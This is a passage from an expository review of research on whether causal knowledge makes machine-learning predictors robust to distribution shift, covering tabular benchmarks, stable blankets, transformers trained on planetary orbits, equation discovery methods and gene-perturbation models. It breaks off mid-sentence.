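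For each task, Nastl and Hardt sorted the inputs by hand, using published research, government sources and a doctor's advice. They labelled an input "causal" only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A broader "arguably causal" set adds inputs that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may also affect them. Of the 25 inputs in the diabetes task, four are causal: education, smoking history, sex and marital status. The arguably causal set has 17, including diet and body mass, which influence diabetes but which people also change after a diagnosis. Six more, such as high blood pressure, are effects of diabetes.

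Nastl and Hardt then trained about 42,000 models, from ensembles of decision trees to neural networks, and selected among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training settings. In all 16 tasks, the models that used every input were the most accurate, up to error bars, in both the training settings and the new ones.

Some of the differences are small. For diabetes and unemployment, all the plotted accuracies in the new setting are within about one percentage point of each other, including that of a predictor that gives everyone the same answer. For income, they span about 20 points. So in some tasks, the evidence shows only that the causal predictors were no better. In seven tasks, the models limited to causal inputs did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone.

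Using only causal inputs generally didn't reduce the accuracy lost in moving to the new setting, so there is little reason on that ground to consider causal predictors safer. The loss was significantly smaller with all inputs in seven tasks. It was smaller with causal inputs only in predicting hospital deaths, because the model gave every patient the same prediction.

The most surprising results concern inputs that are effects of the target, like the gauge reading in the beam example. Nastl and Hardt could identify such inputs in five tasks. Predictors that used only these inputs did no better than a constant guess in the old settings, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new one. Yet adding these inputs to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new setting in all five tasks.

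Sorting inputs by hand can lead to mistakes, so Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models, most of them to check the result. They removed causal inputs one at a time, added single inputs to the broader set, and tried 500 random subsets of inputs in each of 14 tasks. Subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, which was to predict whether pupils at new schools would answer a question correctly in an online learning tool. Accuracy at those schools rose when the model was not given the skill that the question tested. That skill almost certainly affects whether a pupil answers correctly, so this exception does not support the causal approach.

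Automatic methods did no better. Invariant risk minimisation and related methods never improved on ordinary training with the arguably causal inputs in the eight tasks that had enough training settings to test them. Invariant causal prediction identified causes in only one of six tasks.

Two later papers report gains from causal guidance, but they make different comparisons. *CAFE* (2026) describes a method that uses an estimated causal structure to construct new inputs from the recorded ones. On American census data, the method kept between 91.4 and 95.2 per cent of its performance when moved to other states or from 2014 to 2018. A rival method that constructs inputs from correlations did worse than the recorded inputs in two of the three shifts. This is evidence against constructing inputs carelessly, but it does not show that the recorded inputs should be discarded. *Causally-Guided Diffusion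 for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) reports better accuracy than competing methods in new settings, but it selects inputs that give low and steady error across settings, whether or not they are causes.

### Why the guarantee did not help

Nastl and Hardt point out that these results do not contradict the mathematics. The worst-case guarantee for causal predictors assumes arbitrarily large interventions on the inputs, an unchanged mechanism for Y, and data on all of Y's direct causes. Tables of this kind probably violate all three assumptions.

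In the three-variable example, the causal predictor became the better one only when the gauge's noise variance exceeded three times its original value. Shifts between American states may be much smaller than the unplugging of a gauge. Nastl and Hardt also simulated systems with shifts of increasing strength, and using all the inputs worked best unless the shift was strong and acted only on the effects of the target. They offer an explanation for the real data. If two settings contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best predictor for one is also the best for the other, and a flexible model with every input will come closest to it.

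The mechanism that produces Y may also change. Nastl and Hardt mention that reducing class sizes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California. A predictor based on class size would be wrong in one of these states, even though class size is a cause in both.

In a reply titled *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) address the third condition, complete causes. They attribute the result to hidden variables that affect both the inputs and the target and that differ between settings. When such a variable shifts, so does the relationship between the recorded causes and the target. Other inputs, causal or not, can then help by containing information about the hidden variable.

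In the beam example, suppose an unrecorded heatwave makes every beam bend by 2 more than before. The causal predictor misses by U, whose mean is now 2, so its mean squared error rises from 1 to 1 + 2² = 5. The two-input predictor misses by (U − V)/2, whose mean is now 1, so its error rises from 0.5 to only 1.5. Its error rises less because it uses the gauge, which records part of the heat's effect, while the load records none. The errors would be the same if the heat also changed the loads.

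Reddy and colleagues report that, in their experiments, hidden variables of this kind are common in real tables and informative non-causal inputs improve accuracy in new settings. Their explanation fits the five tasks in which using effects of the target as inputs helped. The evidence is indirect because nobody can measure the hidden variables in these tables. Mild shifts alone could also produce much the same pattern.

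### Effects that stay stable

Besides using causes alone or every input, a predictor can use the causes plus any other inputs whose relationship to the outcome stays the same in the new conditions. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with skin cancer. A model predicts the disease from two causes and two symptoms, and must work in a population with a different skin tone. Skin tone affects one symptom, so that symptom's relationship to the disease may change. If the other symptom arises in the same way in both populations, a predictor that uses it together with the causes is as stable as the causal predictor and more accurate.

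Suppose the beam has two gauges, each with noise variance 1. One is exposed to tampering, and the other is in a sealed case. The best predictor from the load and the sealed gauge is their average, and the best predictor from all three inputs is the average of the three.

| Change to the exposed gauge | Error using load only | Error using load and sealed gauge | Error using all three |
|---|---|---|---|
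| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Noise variance doubled to 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Set at random with variance 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Set at random with variance 30 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |

The load and the sealed gauge form what statisticians call the *stable blanket* of Y. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, define it for a stated set of variables on which somebody may intervene, which must not include Y. The stable blanket contains:

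- the direct causes of Y;
- the direct effects of Y, leaving out any that somebody may intervene on and anything those affect;
- the other direct causes of the effects that remain. If heat also moves the sealed gauge, for example, a thermometer helps to correct its reading.

Kühne and colleagues prove that, under every allowed intervention, the ideal predictor based on the stable blanket is at least as accurate as any predictor that does not use the excluded effects or anything they affect. The causal predictor uses none of these variables, so it can never be more accurate. If the stable blanket is known, restricting a model to the causes alone can reduce accuracy and does not improve stability.

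The stable blanket also beats predictors that use the excluded inputs if the interventions are strong enough. In the table, using all three inputs is still best if the exposed gauge becomes only a little noisier. Kühne and colleagues give two conditions, either of which makes the stable blanket optimal in the worst case. The first is that, for every allowed intervention, there is another that keeps the distribution of the stable blanket the same but makes the excluded inputs useless for predicting Y once the other inputs are known. The second is that an intervention can replace all the exposed effects with independent noise, and that every direct effect of Y downstream of an exposed effect is itself exposed.

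A counterexample, adapted here to beams, shows why that last clause is needed. Half of the beams are cracked, and a scanner reports whether each one is. The report is always right in slow mode and wrong one time in ten in quick mode. Inspectors choose the mode partly based on the beam's condition, and how they choose may change. The mode is therefore an exposed effect of the crack, and the report is downstream of the mode. The stable blanket excludes both and is empty, so its predictor gives every beam a 50 per cent chance of being cracked, with a mean squared error of 0.25. But the report is right at least nine times in ten however the inspectors choose, so a predictor that gives a 90 per cent chance of a crack when the report is "cracked" and 10 per cent otherwise has an error of at most 0.09.

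### When people react to the predictor

The settings in Nastl and Hardt's tables differ for ordinary reasons, not because anyone was trying to mislead the model. Shifts can be much harsher when people benefit from a particular prediction. Kühne and colleagues give the example of an insurer that prices car policies by the car's colour and number of safety features. Adding safety features lowers both the premium and the risk of a claim, but choosing a different colour may lower only the premium.

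In one real case, American credit scoring companies traditionally counted a credit card that an applicant was only authorised to use as if it were the applicant's own. Firms then began to sell places on strangers' well-kept accounts, which improved the buyer's score without changing how the buyer repaid debts. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate that one such account would move 28 per cent of "subprime" borrowers into a better credit class. Leaving out this unstable input made no significant difference to the score's overall accuracy, but it reduced accuracy for people with two or fewer accounts of their own.

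Kühne and colleagues prove that when people want a favourable prediction and weigh it against the effort or expense of changing their data, using the stable blanket leaves the predictor's owner at least as well off as using the causes alone. The same holds when an opponent wants to maximise the error, but the causes alone can do better when the opponent has other aims. They also tested the idea in a physical tunnel with a coloured light source and several sensors, where the opponent could disturb the last pair of sensors. The predictor that used every sensor was the only one the opponent could manipulate, and it did worst when the opponent had many disturbances to choose from.

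The same trial shows how easily a causal graph can be wrong. Kühne and colleagues first drew a graph from the device's documentation, and in that graph the stable blanket contained only the light source. Another method ignored the graph and searched three training settings for sets of predictors that were stable and accurate. It added the middle pair of sensors and made smaller errors. Kühne and colleagues suspect that background light, which the graph left out, affects all the sensors.

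### Choosing with a few samples from the new setting

An analyst often doesn't know which effects will stay stable, but can collect a few labelled examples from the new setting. Kostin and colleagues ask when causal knowledge helps in this situation. They fit linear predictors to plentiful data from the old setting, each using a different candidate set of inputs. In the skin-cancer example, one set contains only the causes and the other adds the doubtful symptom.

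The answer depends on the *margin*, the difference in mean squared error between the best candidate and the others in the new setting. Causal knowledge helps if the margins are at least of the order of

log(number of candidate sets) / (number of labelled examples from the new setting)

provided that the old data are plentiful and the distribution of the inputs has not changed too drastically. The analyst can then match the best candidate. In favourable cases, the number of new examples needed is proportional only to the number of inputs. Without causal knowledge, it is also inversely proportional to the excess error that the analyst will tolerate.

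If the margin is below this order, no method can reliably do as well as the better candidate, even with only two candidates and unlimited old data. In the beam example with one gauge, the candidates are the load alone and the load with the gauge. The margin is 0.5 if the gauge is unchanged but only 0.025 if its noise variance has risen to 2.9, in which case the analyst needs about 20 times as many new examples to tell the candidates apart. Simple cross-validation, which compares the candidates' average errors on the new examples, may need about 400 times as many, because the number it needs grows with the inverse square of the margin. Kostin and colleagues avoid this larger requirement by combining the candidates more carefully.

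They also show that, in linear systems, large shifts produce large margins. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful after a large shift, which agrees with Nastl and Hardt's simulations. A small margin is also less worrying than it sounds, because choosing the wrong candidate worsens performance by at most that margin.

### Predicting an outcome and changing it

All these comparisons score a model by how well it predicts Y. A model can predict well and still give bad advice, as Nastl and Hardt acknowledge with a medical case. Researchers in the 1990s used records from 78 American hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat the low-risk patients at home. In the records, patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death than others because hospitals sent them to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them.

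A predictor that uses asthma would be accurate in any new hospital with the same policy, and it would score well on a test like Nastl and Hardt's. Using it to decide who can go home would be dangerous, because patients sent home lose the treatment that made their risk low. Using only causes as inputs would not necessarily fix this, since asthma is plausibly a cause of the outcome, partly through the treatment it leads to. The predictor has to include the treatment, or someone has to work out separately what happens without it.

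### What must a robust agent have learned?

The results so far concern whether causal knowledge leads to robust performance. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove a theorem in the opposite direction. An agent here is any system that makes decisions based on what it observes in order to obtain a payoff. Its *regret* is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible. If the regret is low under a large enough set of shifts, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that matter to the payoff from the agent's choices. The reconstruction becomes exact as the regret goes to zero.

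An agent's bets can reveal a causal effect. Suppose an agent wins 1 if it correctly predicts whether a beam will bend by more than some limit. It is told that a technician will put a heavy load on the beam with probability q, and will otherwise clamp the beam straight. If a heavy load bends the beam past the limit with probability p, the chance of a large bend is qp, so an agent with no regret should bet on a large bend exactly when qp is more than 1/2. An observer can therefore learn p without looking at a beam, by raising q gradually and noting when the agent switches its bet. If the agent switches at q = 0.625, then p must be 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8. If the agent's regret may be as high as 0.02, the same switch only places p between 0.784 and 0.816.

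The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The shifts include interventions on every relevant variable, along with random mixtures of these interventions.
- The agent has a good policy for each shift, so it must be told about the shift or be able to detect it.
- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its payoff, as a bet does not affect the beam.
- No single policy is best under every shift.
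- The observer knows the payoff rule, and the system's probabilities do not happen to cancel exactly.

Nastl and Hardt's result is compatible with this theorem. Their models faced one natural shift in each task, far from every intervention on every variable, and a model can handle a single shift well without any causal knowledge. A causal model also differs from a causal predictor. An agent that knows the whole beam system knows that the gauge reading is an effect of the bending. It would use the reading while the gauge works and ignore it if told that someone had unplugged the gauge. A causal predictor ignores the gauge in both cases, so it has more regret than necessary whenever the gauge works.

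The assumption about decisions excludes most agents that act on the world. Richens and colleagues covered such agents in a 2025 sequel, *General Agents Contain World Models*, which considers many goals instead of many shifts. Its result applies when the environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. If the agent achieves a wide enough range of goals that take several steps, an observer can use its choices to estimate the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. The estimate improves as the agent masters longer goals. This is not possible in general for an agent that pursues only immediate goals. The recovered model gives the effects of the agent's own actions in one environment. It contains less than the causal model in the earlier theorem because it need not show which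 variables within a state affect which others.

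## When does a model trained on physical data learn the physical law?

A planet moves around its star in an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler found. Anyone who knows the ellipse can predict the planet's position, provided that nothing disturbs it. If a passing body pushed the planet onto a different orbit, predictions from the old ellipse would fail, but Newton's law of gravitation would still hold. Whatever path the planet takes, the force between it and the star is proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The law is therefore stable under many interventions that change the ellipse.

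A neural network can predict undisturbed orbits accurately with either kind of knowledge, so its accuracy on them cannot show which kind it has learned.

### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system is a sequence of 1,000 observations of the positions of a star and up to ten planets, at intervals of a week or six months. The researchers divided the range of each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate "word", so that the positions would resemble text. The network has 109 million adjustable parameters and learned to predict the next position from the earlier ones.

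The network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variance in planets' positions (R² above 0.9999) in solar systems outside its training data. Planets move slowly, so even a crude guess can do well on this measure. But the network's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead, than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

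### The inductive bias probe

A model's *inductive bias* is its tendency to learn some patterns rather than others when many fit the same few examples. A physicist who saw a few values of an unfamiliar quantity would probably try to explain them using masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues devised the *inductive bias probe* to test whether a trained model generalises from the same quantities.

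One of their simpler cases is a walker on a line with five positions. The model's input is a list of moves, each of which is left, right or stay. The walker's position is the *state*, which is all that anyone needs to know about the past moves to work out what can happen next. For example, starting from position 1, the lists "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to position 2. The probe works as follows:

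1. Give each position a label of 0 or 1 at random.
2. Take 100 lists of moves, label each according to its final position, and *fine-tune* the model on them, which means continuing its training so that it predicts the labels.
3. Record the model's predictions for other lists.
4. Go back to the original model and repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of lists. Two lists that end at the same position should always get the same prediction, and two that end at different positions should often get different ones.

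Both comparisons are necessary because a model that predicts 1 for every list would pass the first. The probe measures consistency instead of accuracy because several labellings may fit a small set of examples.

The state of a planet and its star consists of six numbers: the two masses, and two coordinates each for the relative position and velocity. Two orbits almost never share exactly the same state, so the probe has to measure how similar their states are. Vafa and colleagues created 100 small datasets, each with a different weighted sum of the six numbers as its label, and fine-tuned the transformer on each. They compared its predictions with those of an *oracle*, a simple model given the true state. If the transformer had generalised from the state, it would have made similar predictions for the same pairs of points as the oracle. Instead, it often made similar predictions for orbits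 in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

### Five laws of gravity

The researchers also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force itself. They first gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They then used 10,000 simulated systems and applied *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the predicted forces in five samples, which they call galaxies.

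| Sample | Formula that best fits the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m2) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m1)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m1)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m2))) |
| True law | m1·m2/r² |

The distance between the two bodies is r, their masses are m1 and m2, and each formula omits a constant factor. None of the five resembles Newton's law, and three do not depend on distance. The researchers repeated the exercise with an oracle that has access to the true state and predicts each force from the two most similar labelled examples. The search then recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

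Comparing the formulas found for the five samples tests stability across settings, because a law of gravity should be the same in every sample. It is not an intervention, because nobody changed anything about the planets. The settings also barely differ, since each sample is 1,000 points drawn at random from the same test data, and the predictions for all five come from one fine-tuned model. Vafa and colleagues write that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. A more cautious reading is that no short formula in masses and distance describes its predictions well, so small differences between the samples determine which formula the search returns. An intervention would change one thing, such as the mass of the star, and check whether the predicted force changes as Newton's law requires.

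The comparison with the oracle is also uneven, because the oracle receives the planet's mass while the transformer receives only positions. The force depends on this mass, but light and heavy planets follow practically the same path around a star, so an orbit reveals almost nothing about it. The researchers reduced the problem by including two labelled points from every test system in the training data, which could in principle supply the missing scale. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements together reveal both masses. The probe still gave a poor result, and the formula for the force was m1/exp(r), so missing masses probably don't explain the whole failure.

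A smaller test used three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions and the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the others. They were not told that the numbers were forces. Most predictions were poor, but the test covered only five systems, and newer models might do better.

### What prediction does not require

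Experiments with the board game Othello suggest why a model can predict so well without learning the full state. Different boards can allow the same legal moves, so a model can predict those moves without telling the boards apart. Vafa and colleagues trained several networks on records of games, and the transformer's top prediction for the next move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong while still getting the set of legal moves right. On the probe, where a score of 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.63 for distinguishing boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves.

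Training a network to predict the next item rewards it only for learning distinctions that affect that item. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its next position, so a network can predict that position almost as well without representing the mass.

A model can score low on the probe and still benefit from its original training. The transformer trained on Othello games did no better on the probe than one that had never seen a game, and it was worse at distinguishing different boards (0.62 against 0.84). Yet when both learned to say which player had more pieces on the board, the one trained on games was correct 96 per cent of the time and the other 75 per cent. Across all the networks, those with better probe scores tended to learn such new tasks better, but the relationship was loose for some tasks.

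### Does fine-tuning damage what it is meant to measure?

The probe changes the network's parameters before measuring what it has learned. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that this can destroy the evidence. They keep the network frozen, fit a linear formula that converts its internal activity into a physical quantity, and test the formula on simulations with conditions outside the training range, such as a different stellar mass or gravitational constant. A linear formula cannot compute an inverse-square law by itself, so if it succeeds, the frozen network must have done most of the computation.

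Repeating the orbital experiment in this way recovered the inverse-square pattern with a correlation above 0.90. Methods that adapt the network could reduce the correlation to about 0.05. Fine-tuning changed the deeper layers considerably. The network's predictions came to depend on quantities that stay constant along an orbit, such as mass, and no longer on those that vary, such as speed and distance.

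Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulated supernova, none of the networks had learned to predict the explosion well, so the frozen readout failed. But after full fine-tuning, the average error in predicting the gas's internal energy was only about 18 per cent, because the network had learned the answer during the test. Fine-tuning does not always distort the result. In a simulation of turbulent gas, full fine-tuning gave a correlation of 0.81, almost the same as the 0.83 from the best frozen network.

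The two groups are partly asking different questions. Vafa and colleagues ask what happens when someone adapts a model to a new task. A scientist who fine-tunes the transformer on a few force measurements will get inaccurate force predictions, whatever the network contained beforehand. Vafa and colleagues also point out that many quantities may be readable from a network's activity, and that a readout cannot show which of them the network uses. The criticism of their work is stronger against the claim that the original network had learned nothing like a force. Even so, a correlation of 0.90 leaves about a fifth of the variance unexplained, so the frozen network may have learned the law only approximately.

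### From ellipses to forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the causes of the failure in the transformer's design and training, beginning with the 7,000 bins. Before training, the network represents each bin by a random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins are no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn from data which bins are close together. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, a linear formula could recover only 86 per cent of the variance in the bins' true coordinates. A circular orbit drawn from the recovered coordinates broke up into four blurred clouds. The recovered coordinates therefore do not give the accurate distances needed to compute an inverse-square force.

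Using fewer bins helps. In a simpler problem with a single oscillating coordinate, the unexplained variance was roughly

0.52 × (number of bins)^1.33 / (number of training observations)^1.15

so doubling the number of bins requires slightly more than twice as much data to keep the map equally good. But very few bins give coarse predictions. Liu and colleagues therefore made three other changes:

- **Continuous coordinates.** The network receives and predicts positions as ordinary numbers, so nearby points are similar from the start.
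- **Noise during training.** When a network predicts a long path, it has to use its own earlier predictions as inputs. Small errors then build up, and the simulated planet can crash into its star or fly away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training makes the network less sensitive to such errors. A moderate amount, with a standard deviation of 0.1, worked best.
- **A short memory.** The network can use only the two latest positions instead of the last 100.

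With the first two changes, the network predicted orbits more accurately than the best version with bins at every dataset size tested, but it did not yet contain a precise representation of the force. Liu and colleagues searched each network's layers for the best linear readout of the force and of quantities that describe the ellipse, such as its length and width. The table gives the approximate R² of these readouts.

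| Positions available to the network | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

The reason for the difference is visible in the equation of motion. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + Δt² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at the same speed. The only other quantity the prediction requires is the acceleration, the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given only two positions cannot fit an ellipse to them, so it has to compute the acceleration to predict well. With 100 positions, a network can instead fit the ellipse and continue the curve.

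The networks with longer memories also made smaller errors over many steps, so a developer who chose by held-out accuracy would pick the one that had learned ellipses.

Interventions would distinguish the two networks, but would not always favour the one that learned the force. Suppose someone pushes the planet. After two further observations, the network with the short memory has everything it needs, while most of the positions in the longer memory still lie on the old ellipse. Now suppose someone doubles the mass of the star. The planet's true acceleration would double, but the acceleration implied by the short-memory network's predictions would stay the same. Every orbit in the training data had a star of the same mass, so the network learned how the force depends on distance with that mass built in as a constant. Two positions reveal where the planet is and how fast it is moving, but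 not how strongly the star attracts it, so the network would need at least a third position to detect the change.

Liu and colleagues did not test either intervention. They speculate that networks that represent forces should generalise better to unfamiliar conditions.

### Changing the simulated planets

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, come closer to intervening. They fine-tuned transformers to predict the force on a planet from 25 labelled points per orbit, then tested the models without refitting on orbits with a different stellar mass or eccentricity (how elongated the ellipse is). Their paired simulations change one of these parameters and keep all other random choices the same.

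Some of the transformers were also trained to predict how the network's representation of each body changes from one time step to the next. In some comparisons, this improved the predicted direction of the force after the changes in stellar mass and eccentricity. However, the direction of the force is easier to predict than its size, because gravity points towards the star whatever the star's mass. A test of whether a model has learned the role of mass therefore has to examine the size of the force.

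Christou and colleagues also warn that a better readout of a physical quantity does not automatically make long predictions more reliable. In a separate experiment with pendulum videos, they built the general form of the mechanical equations into the model and used them to generate each forecast step. Over 400 steps, the typical error in a simple pendulum's angle fell from 0.88 to 0.22 radians.

### Methods that return equations

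Some methods return an equation, so a scientist can read the proposed law instead of searching for it inside a network. Vinuesa and colleagues distinguish two main approaches, sparse regression and genetic programming.

*Sparse regression* chooses a few terms from a library of candidates. The best-known version is SINDy, short for "sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics", which Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz published in 2016. For a pendulum with angle θ and angular velocity ω, a scientist would use it as follows:

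1. Record θ and ω at many times, and estimate how fast each is changing.
2. Choose a library of terms, such as 1, θ, ω, θ², θω and sin θ, and compute their values at every recorded time.
3. Fit the rate of change of ω as a weighted sum of all the terms.
4. Drop the terms with small weights and fit the rest again, until no more terms drop out.

For a frictionless pendulum of length L, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, the result should be

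dω/dt = −(g/L) sin θ

If the library also includes rates of change across space, the method can find equations for fluids. Noise is a problem because small measurement errors become large errors in the estimated rates of change. The method also can't find a law if the library lacks the necessary terms.

*Genetic programming* builds formulas from operations such as addition, multiplication and sine, without needing a fixed list of terms. It changes the formulas at random and keeps those that fit well for their length. PySR, which produced the five laws of gravity, uses this method. It looks for the best formula at each level of complexity, so the user can judge whether a better fit justifies a longer formula. Because the terms are not fixed in advance, the search can also produce formulas such as cos(cos(2.19·m1)), which fit a sample but have no physical meaning.

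### Why a short equation can still be dataset-specific

Vinuesa and colleagues argue that short equations tend to generalise better because they discourage overfitting (fitting noise in the data). This is a good reason to prefer them, but a very short equation can still express a dataset-specific correlation, which is a real pattern in the data rather than noise.

In the three-variable example, a search for the best one-term equation for the bending Y returns Y = (2/3)·X2, which uses the gauge. It selects this equation because the error is 2/3, compared with 1 for the equally short Y = X1. If somebody then sets the gauge at random with variance 3, the gauge equation's error rises to 2 + (4/9) × 3, or about 3.3, which is worse than always guessing the average.

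A narrow range of data can have a similar effect. If the pendulum never swings more than 0.1 radians, θ and sin θ differ by less than 0.2 per cent, and a little noise can lead the search to −(g/L)·θ. At 2 radians, this expression gives more than twice the true acceleration. Even the correct equation contains a number, g/L, that holds for only one length. If the length doubles, the term is still right but its weight is wrong, unless the library includes the length.

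Internò and colleagues may provide a real example. They applied PySR to the frozen readout for a simulated red supergiant, a very large star, and obtained an internal energy of about 1.45 times the pressure plus 0.42 times the density times the square of the outward velocity. They interpret the second term as a correction for the energy of convection. But the internal energy of a gas does not include the energy of its bulk motion, so a change in velocity alone should not alter it. The term may instead appear because velocity and internal energy vary together in this star.

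### Scoring equations by their stability

To find an equation that holds under several conditions, it is natural to search data from several conditions. Pfister, Bauer and Peters (2019) do this in *Learning stable and predictive structures in kinetic systems*, using a method called CausalKinetiX. It extends the idea behind invariant causal prediction to systems that change over time, such as chemical concentrations in a cell. The method searches for an equation for the rate of change of one target variable, with the same terms and weights in every experiment.

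For each candidate equation, the method takes one experiment at a time and does the following:

1. Draw a smooth curve through the target's measurements in that experiment, without using the equation.
2. Fit the equation's weights to all the *other* experiments, and use them to predict how fast the target changes in this one.
3. Draw a second smooth curve through the same measurements, but require its slope at each measurement time to equal the predicted rate of change.
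4. Calculate how much worse the second curve fits, as a proportion of the first curve's error.

The score is the average, across experiments, of the proportional increase in squared error from the free curve to the constrained curve. If the error is 1 for the free curve and 1.2 for the constrained curve, the experiment contributes 0.2. If the constrained curve's error is 4, the experiment contributes 3. A candidate therefore gets a low score only if it describes the target well and its weights carry over from the other experiments.

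The comparison uses slopes because a fitted path can pass close to the measurements even when the equation gives the wrong rate of change at many of them. Pfister and colleagues found this with a competing method and recommend plotting the predicted slopes on the data as a routine check.

The beam example doesn't involve change over time, but it shows the effect of leaving out one setting at a time. Setting A is the original system. In setting B the gauge reads at random, and in setting C the load varies more. Each row of the table gives the errors in one setting when the weights are fitted to equal amounts of data from the other two.

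| Setting left out | Load only | Gauge only | Load and gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| B | 1 | 3.81 | 2.00 |
| C | 1 | 2.33 | 0.74 |
| Average | 1 | 2.28 | 1.15 |

The equation with only the load has the lowest average error, although it is the least accurate of the three in setting A. Without setting B, the equation with both inputs would rank first, with an error of 0.5 in each remaining setting. Invariant causal prediction would still report only the load. Pfister and colleagues chose to combine stability with accuracy because the variables common to all stable models may predict poorly. As a result, the top-ranked equation can include an effect of the target if no experiment disturbed that effect.

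The method provably ranks every stable equation above every unstable one, given enough repetitions, frequent enough measurements and some technical conditions. It also ranks individual variables by the share of the best equations that contain them. If the experiments differ enough, only the variables in the true equation appear in all the best equations. The target's equation has to be among the candidates, but the analyst does not need a correct model of how the other variables change.

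### Results on simulated and real reactions

Pfister and colleagues first tested the method on a published model of the reactions that occur when sugar and milk protein are heated together. The target was the concentration of melanoidin, a brown pigment. In more than half of 500 simulations, the method ranked all the direct causes of the target above every other variable. It found the causes better than three competing methods did at every noise level they tried.

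They then used unpublished measurements from living cells. The data covered one target substance and 411 others at 11 times under five experimental conditions, with three repetitions of each. Some conditions raised the target and others lowered it. Each candidate term multiplied the target, or the amount of material not yet converted into it, by up to two of the other substances, which gives about 170,000 possible terms. A screening step reduced these to 100, and the method then scored the roughly 160,000 combinations of three terms.

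The main competing method selected terms only for accuracy on the pooled data. With ten terms, it fitted the five experiments better than CausalKinetiX, with an average squared error of 0.83 compared with 0.96. The researchers then left out each experiment in turn, refitted the weights on the other four, and predicted the one left out. The average error on the left-out experiments was 1.41 for CausalKinetiX and 2.95 for the ten-term model.

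CausalKinetiX probably did better because it selects terms for their stability. Its shorter equation cannot explain the advantage, because a version of the competitor with the same number of terms, three, had an error of 3.45, even worse than the ten-term version.

This comparison is less demanding than predicting a completely new experiment, because each method chose its terms using all five experiments and fitted only the weights without the one left out. That gives CausalKinetiX some advantage, since it had selected terms whose weights carried over between these same five experiments. Nobody altered the selected substances to test whether the target responds as the equation predicts, so Pfister and colleagues recommend using the ranking to choose candidates for such experiments.

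## How well do learned models predict the effects of real perturbations?

The most direct test of a learned relationship is to change part of the system and compare the result with the model's prediction. Cell biologists can now do this for thousands of genes. Climate scientists can't perturb the real climate in a controlled way, but they can perturb a simulated one. Statisticians have built small laboratory devices that carry out interventions automatically.

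### Turning genes down and up

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, and biologists call the amount of RNA from a gene its *expression*. To reduce a gene's expression, they often use *CRISPR interference*. They supply the cell with a form of the protein Cas9 that can attach to DNA but can't cut it. They also supply a short "guide" RNA that matches the DNA near the start of the chosen gene. The guide leads the protein to this spot, where the protein obstructs the copying. CRISPR activation uses a version of the protein that increases expression instead.

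In a *Perturb-seq* experiment, researchers target many genes in one batch of cells. Each cell receives a guide for one gene, or sometimes two. Sequencing then shows which guide the cell received and how much RNA from each gene it contained. The effect of a perturbation is the average expression in cells with that guide minus the average in control cells. Because the guides reach cells largely at random, the experiment is close to a randomised one. It also measures many cells for each targeted gene, whereas the yeast study measured each deletion once.

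Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs, so no laboratory can test every combination. A model that could predict the results of the untested combinations would be very useful.

### Deep models against simple arithmetic

Many candidates are *foundation models*, which are networks trained on a large, general dataset and then adapted to particular tasks. In this field the dataset usually contains gene expression measurements from millions of cells, most of them unperturbed. Developers hoped that networks would learn from these data how genes depend on each other.

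*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other deep networks (GEARS and CPA). The first test used leukaemia cells in which researchers had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. Each model learned from the data on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other 62 pairs. The error was the distance between the predicted and observed expression of the 1,000 most active genes.

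One baseline predicted no change from the control cells. Another added the two single effects:

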